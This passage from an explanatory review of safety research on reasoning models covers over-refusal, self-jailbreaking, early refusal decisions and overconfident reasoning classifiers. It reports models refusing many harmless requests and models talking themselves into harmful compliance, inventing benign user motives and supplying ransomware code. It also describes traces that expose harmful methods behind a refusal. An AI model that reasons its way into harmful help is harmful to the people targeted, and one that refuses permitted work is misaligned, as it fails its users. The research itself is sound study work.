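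The better pattern depends on the requests and on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At the deliberative error rates, a model would give 19 harmful answers and 171 needless refusals. At the assessment-only rates, it would give 39 harmful answers and 27 needless refusals. Deliberation would be better if preventing one harmful answer mattered more than avoiding about seven needless refusals.

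This calculation assumes that making a model deliberate would give it the error rates seen in deliberative traces. The study can't establish that, because nobody assigned the traces at random. Models differ greatly in how often they deliberate, from 26% of traces for o4-mini to 85% for Qwen3 235B Thinking, and in how readily they refuse. The requests that prompt deliberation may also be harder. To account for differences between requests, the researchers compared traces on 297 requests where some models deliberated and others only assessed. The pattern held, with deliberative traces right on 83% of the harmful requests and 79% of the harmless ones, against 59% and 96% for assessment-only traces. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning style, but because different models wrote the two kinds of trace, it could equally reflect other differences between models that tend to deliberate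 and those that don't.

The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. Three language models, with no human annotators, labeled 150 traces to check the classification. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports that at least two of the three agreed on 98% of traces, but random labels would produce such a majority 78% of the time if the three categories were equally common. Most disagreements were over whether a trace was deliberative or assessment-only. GPT-4o-mini labeled 92 traces deliberative, and the majority label changed 18 of these to assessment-only but changed no traces from assessment-only to deliberative.

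When the researchers simulated errors at that rate, accuracy for assessment-only traces moved to about 69% on harmful requests and 90% on harmless ones, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The simulation relabeled traces at random, but the real mistakes may not be random. If GPT-4o-mini mislabeled signs of an approaching refusal as deliberation, it would have put refusals disproportionately in the deliberative group.

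### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The same study compared five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Each cell gives the reasoning model first.

| Pair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Safety calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 |
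| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 |

The researchers estimate that their tests can reliably detect differences of about 0.14 or more, so they treat the QwQ and Gemini pairs as ties. Of the other three families, the reasoning model was better in one and worse in two. None of these models is current, and most of the pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ, for instance, has less than half the parameters of its counterpart.

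o4-mini shows how much the choice of measure matters. By refusals of harmful requests alone, it ranks third among the 17 models in the main comparison. By safety calibration it ranks sixteenth, because it also refused almost half of the harmless requests. GPT-4.1 Mini goes from seventh to first. The researchers direct this point at *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, which ranked reasoning models as the safest using only the harmful-compliance rate.

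Judging safety calibration also depends on how one weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, o4-mini gave 6 fewer harmful answers than GPT-4.1 Mini and 42 more needless refusals. Someone who considers a harmful answer more than seven times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer o4-mini on this test. If only a tenth of the requests were harmful, that threshold would rise to 63 times.

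The Qwen3 comparison is the best controlled, since both versions share a base model. On 600 matched requests, the thinking version did worse than the ordinary one with both harmful and harmless requests. It carried out more of the harmful ones, and after deliberating it supplied code for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment. It also refused a harmless marketing question that mentioned bending the truth. The researchers blame a bias toward refusal in Qwen3's deliberation, but that bias should have reduced harmful compliance. Thinking seems instead to have made the model less accurate with both kinds of request.

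The paper also reports deliberative traces in 79% of the cases where the thinking version was wrong and the ordinary version was right. Deliberation therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but this figure doesn't show that it caused the errors, because 85% of all this model's traces were deliberative. The result also doesn't extend to every Qwen3 model, since Ri and colleagues found that thinking made the much smaller Qwen3-8B more likely to comply.

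### R1 and its distilled copy

DeepSeek R1 was the only reasoning model that clearly beat its ordinary counterpart. To find out whether its traces were responsible, the researchers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitating R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of its own. The distilled model refused 65% of harmful requests and R1 refused 85%, while both refused 8% of harmless ones. Safety calibration in this comparison was 0.57 for the distilled model and 0.77 for R1. The distilled model's traces averaged 4,729 characters and R1's averaged 3,533, so the amount of thinking can't explain R1's advantage.

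The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning explains why R1 is better calibrated than its copy. A late stage of R1's training used a harmlessness reward that scored the whole response, including the trace, and the copy never received that feedback. This is plausible, but R1 is also much larger, with 671 billion parameters to the copy's 32 billion. The researchers point out that DeepSeek V3 is as large as R1 and scored only 0.55. That shows that size isn't sufficient for good calibration, though it could still be necessary. o4-mini and Qwen3 235B Thinking probably went through reinforcement learning too and did badly, so if reinforcement learning is the explanation, the content of the reward must matter. R1's result is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers allowed more randomness in its output, its over-refusal rate doubled from 14% to 28%.

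To test the effect of thinking directly, they told seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Five kept writing reasoning traces. In the two that stopped, safety calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22 for o4-mini but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.54 to 0.52. They take this as a sign that o4-mini depends on its thinking and Gemini does not. But calibration also fell sharply in four of the five models that kept reasoning, by as much as 0.31 in GPT-5 Nano. The instruction itself evidently made models worse, which may fully explain o4-mini's drop.

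### Requests without an agreed answer

HarmBench and OR-Bench label every request as one to refuse or one to answer. Neither is designed to include requests like the firework question, for which a partial answer may be best. The refusal judge had no category for partial answers and counted any response that answered the core question as compliance, even if it included warnings.

Some of the labels are also debatable. A model is supposed to refuse a HarmBench request for a persuasive article arguing that fossil fuels are better, but help with an OR-Bench request for other ways into a restricted building, "keeping in mind safety". Reasonable people could reverse both labels. The reasoning models differed most unpredictably on misinformation, the category that includes the article, with QwQ refusing 29% of those requests and o4-mini refusing 84%. A model that deliberates about such a case and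 goes against the label is not necessarily wrong.

Harmless test requests can also differ from what people really ask. The researchers ran a small check with 25 real messages to ChatGPT that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged although they weren't toxic. No model in the five pairs refused more than 12% of them, and o4-mini, which had refused 49% of the OR-Bench requests, refused none. The estimate is rough with so few messages, but the contrast is large. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that a model can look well calibrated on one over-refusal test and refuse heavily on another. On older over-refusal tests, by contrast, the six recent models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) scored close to perfect, which leaves little room to detect any effect of deliberation.

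A better test of ambiguity keeps the task the same and changes only the apparent purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 115 sets of requests. Each set has benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version that preserve its meaning and ambiguity. A grader model scored the answers of 20 models for harm and helpfulness.

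Given sets of five wordings of the same dual-use request, models on average answered all five safely in 53% of sets and none safely in 21%. In the other 25%, the safety of the answer depended on the wording. o3 had the same problem with the firing-circuit request. If models had reliably examined what an answer could enable, small changes in phrasing should have mattered less.

Staying general did not reliably make an answer safe. The grader judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models may have chosen high-level answers for the riskiest requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that being general makes answers less safe. Still, it suggests that a model given the firework question should consider what an answer would reveal,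 as well as how much detail to leave out, because a high-level explanation can expose the mechanism or weak point that someone needs.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested whether models failed to notice the danger or noticed it and answered badly anyway. After an unsafe answer, they showed the model the same request again and asked whether an unrestricted response, a limited response or a refusal would be appropriate. They recorded a failure of detection if the model chose an unrestricted response, and a failure of execution if it chose either of the others. Both were common. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of execution, but that does not necessarily mean it had given the requests enough scrutiny, because the follow-up question prompts the model to consider how to respond. A model that recognizes a risk when asked may never have considered it while answering, which would also be a failure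 of scrutiny. Reading the original traces could show whether it had.

The study did not vary thinking time, and its token limits may have put some reasoning models at a disadvantage. Several open-weight models could write only 1,000 tokens in total. The three lowest scores for safe helpfulness went to models in this group that can write a reasoning trace, and the limit may have cut off some of their responses before the answer was complete.

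Four students rated the harm in one model's answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and they disagreed most about answers to dual-use requests. On those, each student's rating differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points, about twice as much as on benign or malicious requests. The automated grader rated dual-use answers as less harmful than the students did, so by the students' standard the models may have been less safe than the results indicate. Deciding what counts as a refusal can also be hard. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three human annotators disagreed on about 11% of responses to XSTest, typically when a model had partly complied.

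*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree: mistakes in applying the instructions, unclear instructions, and differences in values. Care and clearer instructions can reduce the first two. When values differ, as over how freely to discuss sexual behavior, a longer reasoning trace can set out the considerations but can't produce an answer everyone accepts.

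A low refusal rate on specialized requests can mean either good judgment or no safeguards. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research, therefore adds 15 requests that have no protective or medical purpose. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of them.

Models can also identify the decisive consideration and still refuse when researchers think they should help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75% of the time, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. Some users would dispute which rules deserve to be broken. Still, in 57.5% of cases the responses discussed the reason that undermined the rule, so many of the refusals can't be attributed to missing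 it.

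## Is the decision made before the thinking begins?

If a model's reasoning mentions the decisive consideration but its answer ignores it, the model may have settled on that answer before it began to reason. Ri and colleagues make the fullest case that current models often settle on answers this early. They ran four experiments on four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

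The study used requests that are hard for these models. Most of the 2,500 harmful requests are worded to hide their purpose, and the 2,885 harmless ones come from collections meant to provoke needless refusals. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B carried out 87% of the harmful requests and refused 6% of the harmless ones, while gpt-oss-20b carried out 27% and refused 45%.

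### Predicting the outcome from the first token

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights on requests with known outcomes, then test the probe on other requests. A linear probe does little computation, so if it succeeds, the hidden state must already contain the information in an accessible form.

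Ri and colleagues trained probes to predict refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the thinking trace. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is how often a probe ranks a refusal and a compliant response in the correct order, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks refusals above compliant responses. To predict whether the model will refuse a particular request, a probe also needs a cutoff. With a cutoff, the probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) of 76 to 88%.

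The text of the first token predicted almost nothing. A classifier given only this text scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the combined set of requests. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in two small DeepSeek models: nearly all their responses begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they end in a refusal.

The researchers also looked for the signal earlier, at 20 positions in the user's request. It was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end. During the trace, refusals and compliant responses became harder to tell apart, then easier again at the end. Five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same dip.

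### Cutting the trace short

If the outcome is settled early, a model that has to answer partway through its trace should give consistent answers. To test this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each request and cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. They then had the model write eight final answers from each cut trace. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, the continuation variance is

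$$4q(1-q)$$

When refusal and compliance are equally likely, $q = 0.5$ and the variance is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, the maximum. When the model refuses 95% of the time, the variance is $4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.19$. If all the answers agree, it is 0. The variance of eight fair coin tosses would average 0.875 rather than 1, because the tosses often split unevenly by chance.

In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts. The researchers conclude that thinking mostly follows a course set at its start. But an average of 0.2 could mean that every trace is about 95% settled, or that nearly a quarter are still 50/50 and the rest are completely settled.

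A larger gap in the argument is that the measure shows how consistent the answers are at each cut but doesn't compare one cut with another. If a model complies in all eight answers at the 20% cut and refuses in all eight at 100%, its continuation variance is zero at both points, even though the thinking in between reversed the decision. Low variance therefore shows that a short trace is enough to produce a consistent answer, but not whether more thinking would have changed that answer.

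### Thinking on and off

Comparing answers with and without thinking avoids this problem. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without, and took the majority decision from each set. The two decisions matched for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless.

None of the four models improved on both kinds of error. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to comply, which reduced needless refusals but increased harmful compliance. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A majority vote can hide small improvements, so the researchers also counted any shift in a request's refusal rate. The conclusion held, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

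This is strong evidence that thinking does not make these models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence that the models decide before they think, because thinking may change as many as three decisions in ten, even if the changes are not improvements overall. The models shifted in opposite directions, so the effect must depend on something about each model, such as its training.

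### Changes of direction within a trace

Many traces seem to weigh a request, leaning one way and then the other. To find out whether such changes affect the answer, Ri and colleagues took 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests and sampled four traces for each. Three language models labeled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Wherever a trace changed direction, the researchers cut it just before and just after the change and generated 100 final answers from each cut. They measured the effect as

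$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals, and $s$ is $+1$ for a turn toward refusal and $-1$ for a turn toward compliance. If a trace turns toward refusal and the refusals rise from 10 to 60 out of 100, $\Delta$ is $+0.5$. A positive value means that the answers moved the way the text did.

Only 15 to 34% of traces changed direction, and 71 to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. In about three quarters of cases, the outcome was already fixed before the change, with at least 95% of the answers agreeing. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 changes of direction per trace, but only about one trace in ten contained a change that affected the outcome, assuming no trace had more than one. When a change had a significant effect, the answers moved in the direction of the text 87 to 98% of the time. Real deliberation seems possible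 in these models but rare.

Some of the changes had no effect because the outcome could hardly move further in that direction. If 98 of 100 answers are already refusals, a turn toward refusal can hardly add any. The more informative cases are those where the text argues against a fixed outcome and the outcome doesn't change, but the published percentages combine the two. The sentence labels are also imperfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 among the three labeling models. Still, the experiment gives reason for caution about judging deliberation from the text alone, as studies do when they sort traces into deliberative and assessment-only ones.

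Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reach a similar view and call much safety reasoning a "rubber stamp". They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, two of which Ri and colleagues had also tested. The reasoning usually contained no harmful content, but when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. This pattern is consistent both with reasoning that causes the decision and with reasoning that only reflects a decision already made.

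### What the probe may be detecting

The probe result is the most striking of the four and the easiest to overinterpret, because the probe may be detecting the topic of the request rather than a decision. If a model refuses most requests about weapons and answers most requests for fiction, a probe that detects only the topic would predict the outcome well, and so might a person who saw only the request. The text control that Ri and colleagues used doesn't rule this out, because it contained the first token of the trace but not the request. A classifier trained on the requests would show how much of the outcome is predictable without looking inside the model.

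A probe may also detect that a model has recognized harm, which is different from deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracked the internal signals of a medical language model as it read plainly unsafe requests. A safety concern appeared during reading for 11 of the 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared for six harmful requests that the model carried out. Signs of refusal mostly emerged only once the model began to write. The sample is tiny, but the six cases show that recognizing harm doesn't guarantee a refusal.

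The same distinction matters for a result that seems to contradict the idea that the decision is made early. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to track a "refusal score" through the whole trace. In models with poor safety training, the score rose, stayed high for most of the thinking, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-trained models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no cliff.

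The cliff does not establish that a model can intend to refuse throughout its trace and change its mind at the end. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on 256 examples that contrasted refusals of harmful requests with answers in ordinary conversations. The two groups differ in the harmfulness of the request as well as in the outcome, so a high score could mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful. Ri and colleagues' probe is less prone to this problem because they trained it on what each model did with difficult requests, both harmful and harmless. Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the thinking short made refusals more common, so the thinking in these models did affect the outcome, and made it worse.

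A third possibility is that a probe detects what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the hidden state just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer in the same states, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Someone who tested the model just before it named its final answer could easily have mistaken upcoming text for a settled decision.

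This didn't happen when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, using different questions and a different kind of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. For refusals, the hidden state at "Okay" may already contain the gist of the sentence that will follow. If that sentence then pushes the model toward refusing or complying, the probe is predicting how the thinking begins, and the decision still depends on the thinking.

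### When different traces lead to different answers

Comparing several traces for the same request can help separate the effect of the request from the effect of the trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) did this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. They sampled five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores, first across all answers to a prompt and then across answers that share a trace.

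| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the trace made the answers more alike in every model, and they conclude that the trace influences the decision. Ri and colleagues had found the same consistency among answers from one trace but took it as a sign that the trace matters little. Consistency alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether other traces for the same request would lead to different answers.

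The averages overstate the effect, because small groups look more uniform than large ones. Suppose that the trace has no influence, and that 24 of 25 answers score 1 and one scores 0 by chance. The standard deviation for all 25 is 0.196. If we divide the answers into five groups of five, the standard deviation is 0.4 in one group and 0 in the other four, for an average of 0.08. This drop is proportionally larger than in any model except gpt-oss-20b.

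Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For a request about committing identity theft, two of the Llama-based model's five traces each led to full compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three each led to refusal in all ten. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this split. Every model had some prompts where the outcome depended almost entirely on which trace it happened to write.

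Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for each of two models and looked for the point where the outcome became fixed. They gave the model the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish thinking and answer ten times from each point. Because the model continues thinking, this method tests whether later reasoning can change the outcome, unlike Ri and colleagues' truncation experiment.

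In the Llama-based model, outcomes often became uniform after a single sentence. Some traces for the identity-theft request began by noting that someone was asking the model how to do it, and one of these openings led to refusal in all 15 trials. Others began as if the model itself were working out how a person might do it, and one of those led to almost full compliance, though another usually led to refusal. Openings with nearly the same meaning could produce opposite decisions, and the openings had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model.

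Yang and colleagues also found that the start of a response affects whether a model complies. They made two small DeepSeek models begin their responses to harmful requests with one safety-related token, such as "Safety". Harmful compliance fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. The requests were the same, so they alone couldn't have determined the outcome. For these models, it is more accurate to say that the decision often forms as the thinking begins than before it. Ri and colleagues' sentence experiment would miss this because it counts only changes of direction, and an opening sentence has no earlier direction to change.

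In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome formed gradually over the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training may explain the contrast, since gpt-oss-20b was trained with deliberative alignment, while the DeepSeek model learned by imitation and may have picked up the form of deliberation without its function. But the models also differ in size and in the prompts selected for them. The printed examples for the DeepSeek model include identity theft and a panic-inducing fake news story. Those for gpt-oss-20b include a question about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm and a request for a post against surrogacy. These are closer to the firework question, and a model might reasonably need longer to decide about them.

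Such prompts are a selected minority. Across all the prompts, gpt-oss-20b's answers barely varied from trace to trace, which agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that most outcomes are predictable. But a predictable outcome can still depend on thinking, just as a good student who always gets the same answer to a long division still has to work it out.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Deciding early is not a fault when a request is easy to judge, and research outside safety supports a link between early answers and easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b during multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could read the final answer almost from the start, well before another model reading the trace could identify it. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the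 answer became readable gradually.

One measure was how much faster or slower the probe improved than the model reading the trace. A value near zero means that the written reasoning and the internal answer developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. Visible changes of mind also weren't just for show, since DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about twice as often per step on questions where it lacked steady confidence from the start.

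Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar difference in five small models that reason only when asked. Before the models began reasoning, a probe could predict their answers to yes-or-no questions about anachronisms and social behavior with an AUROC of at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

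Cox and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states that predicted an answer helped cause it. When they pushed those states along the direction the probe had found, answers flipped more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. But they pushed throughout the reasoning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the state before reasoning began. In the one reasoning model they checked, neither kind of push flipped many answers. Early answers could also change. On anachronisms, where the early answer was easiest to read from the hidden states, replacing the model's reasoning with a misleading argument changed the answer more than half the time in every model.

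The ease of the requests can't fully explain Ri and colleagues' results, though. If their models decided early because the requests were clear, the early decisions should mostly have been right, yet Qwen3-8B carried out 87% of the harmful requests. A disguised request can seem easy to a model that has missed the disguise. The model then decides quickly, confidently and wrongly, and nothing in its thinking prompts it to reconsider.

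A request can also be hard in a way that prevents an early decision. In the long-document test, where higher effort made gpt-oss-120b much safer, the model had to connect scattered passages before it had anything to refuse. Most requests in Ri and colleagues' tests probably require less piecing together, and more judgment of the kind a model can make as soon as it has read the prompt.

Even within one model, the timing depends on the task and the training. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. With thinking on, the decision became readable only during the trace. After the researchers trained the model to give the decision directly, it was readable by the end of the prompt. In the original model, thinking reduced how often the assistant interrupted when it should have stayed silent from 99% to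 23%, but raised the share of useful interventions it missed from 3% to 58%. Thinking made the decisions much better overall, but it again reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

Ri and colleagues' main models are moderate in size, and larger ones might use their thinking differently. Results from Boppana and colleagues give some reason to expect even earlier decisions in larger models. When they compared DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU, answers were generally readable earlier in the larger ones, probably because those models could answer more of the questions without reasoning. On harder science questions, the 671-billion-parameter model still needed to reason to reach its answer.

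## When does more thinking do harm?

Even if a model's first judgment usually stands, further thinking can do harm. Over a long trace, the model can abandon a correct judgment, become overconfident or lose track of the question. The trace can also expose dangerous text and keep the user waiting. These are all forms of overthinking, but they have different causes, and a smaller thinking budget would fix only some of them.

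### Reasoning into compliance

A model can identify a request as harmful and then make up a reason to help. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in many open-weight reasoning models whose reasoning training covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. Typically, the model writes in its reasoning trace that the request looks illegal, then assumes that the user is a security professional or a curious student, although nothing in the request suggests it.

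The researchers gave the reasoning models 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT and let them think for 500 tokens. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the ordinary models they were built from. The researchers then used GPT-5 to search the reasoning traces for excuses of this kind. It found at least one in the traces for 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

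The models could usually recognize the harm. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models labeled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. The researchers also found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the reasoning examples for one model, s1.1, so it hadn't copied the habit from them.

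Charitable assumptions are reasonable for the firework question, but a mistake when the request is for a plan to steal customers' credit card details.

To test what the excuses do, Yong and Bach took 102 cases from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 and regenerated each excuse until they got a sentence without one. They then compared how the excuses and the replacements affected two measures of the model's internal state, one linked to compliance and one to seeing a request as harmful. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements changed neither by more than 0.2. Pushing the internal state back toward "harmful" right after an excuse made refusals more common. But the compliance score was already strongly positive at the end of the request, before the model had written any of its trace. The excuses may therefore strengthen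 an existing tendency to comply more often than they overturn a decision to refuse.

Yong and Bach suggest that Jiang and colleagues' models were safer with an empty reasoning trace because it left no room for excuses. This can be only part of the explanation, because at least 40% of the harmful answers in Yong and Bach's own tests did not follow an excuse.

Adding safety examples to the training data looks like a better remedy than shortening the reasoning budget. When the researchers added 50 STAR-1 examples to s1.1's 1,000 training examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning trace, so the model had learned to refuse even when it made excuses. It had also become less compliant in general. Since STAR-1 made other models refuse more harmless questions, this remedy needs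 testing on such questions too.

### Harmful text behind a safe answer

A refusal does not remove what the model has already written in its trace. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o separately judge the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on its output. The table shows the share of each that GPT-4o judged safe.

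| Harmful requests | R1 answers | R1 traces | 70B answers | 70B traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of laws and company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Disguised requests | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The reasoning traces were less safe than the final answers in every comparison, and the gap was widest for disguised requests. For those requests, at least 14% of R1's responses must have combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Far more had an unsafe answer, so for these models unsafe answers were a bigger problem than unsafe traces followed by safe answers.

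Zhou and colleagues describe two patterns. In the more serious one, the model works through harmful methods in its trace, notes only at the end that they are illegal, and then refuses. In the milder one, the model spots the problem early and looks for a safer way to help, but mentions some related information as it does so. For example, when asked to help get around plagiarism checkers, one model planned advice on honest paraphrasing. This behavior is close to what safe-completion training encourages, so the table probably overstates the danger.

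The danger also depends on who can read the trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, so a refusal at the end does not withhold any harmful material the trace contains. Hiding the trace keeps it from most users, but not from every attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model card for an open-weight safety classifier, reserves raw traces for developers and safety practitioners.

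A shorter budget could backfire here because, in the more serious pattern, the model recognizes the harm only after producing the methods. A cap could cut off the recognition and leave the methods. Restricting access to the trace is the most direct remedy, but it isn't available for open-weight models. For those, training would have to teach the model to consider harm before methods. Rewarding traces for looking safe could teach the model to hide the harmful material.

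### Overconfidence in safety classifiers

Companies often run a safety classifier alongside a chatbot to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The classifier gives each text a score, and the company blocks texts that score above a cutoff. Because most messages are harmless, a company may accept false alarms on only 1% of them, or fewer. What matters then is the classifier's recall, the share of unsafe texts it catches, at that limit:

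$$\text{recall at } \alpha = P(s \ge \tau_\alpha \mid \text{unsafe}), \quad \text{where } P(s \ge \tau_\alpha \mid \text{safe}) = \alpha$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the company allows, and $\tau_\alpha$ is the cutoff that produces it.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it with and without written reasoning on nine datasets. Reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% at the default cutoff, but sharply reduced recall under strict limits on false positives.

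| False alarms allowed | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Average accuracy doesn't show this loss because it is measured at a cutoff that many services couldn't use. At the default cutoff, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If a service received a million messages and 10,000 were unsafe, the classifier would catch 7,690 of those and block about 151,000 safe messages. With cutoffs set to flag 1% of safe messages, the reasoning and direct versions would each block about 9,900 of them, but the reasoning version would catch 1,380 unsafe messages and the direct version 4,000.

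The researchers attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the scores of texts that the classifier got wrong. If two safe texts in a hundred score 0.99, a 1% limit on false positives forces the cutoff above 0.99, and the classifier then misses every unsafe text that scores 0.98. In one case, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. As its reasoning turned to scams and vulnerable people, the probability rose to 99%.

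Averages over many false alarms showed the same rise, but the researchers had selected cases that ended in a false alarm, so the score had to finish high. The clustering of scores across all the texts is more convincing evidence.

Training seems to have made the problem much worse. Before training, Llama-3-8B's recall at the 1% limit was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, a gap of about 2 points. After training, the gap was 26 points. One possible reason is that every training example ends in a definite verdict, so the classifier learns to reach a confident verdict even when the case is doubtful. But training can't be the whole cause, since QwQ-32B, which had no such training, had a recall of 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without.

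Making the untrained Llama model argue both sides before deciding helped only a little, raising its recall on one test set from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% when it answered directly. Chegini and colleagues got better results by averaging the scores a model gave with and without reasoning. In tests of whether an answer agreed with its source documents, QwQ-32B's recall was 58.0% with averaging, 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning. On safety, averaging did about as well as answering directly in five ordinary models. For a service with a strict limit, a direct classifier is the safer choice until someone trains a reasoning classifier to express doubt.

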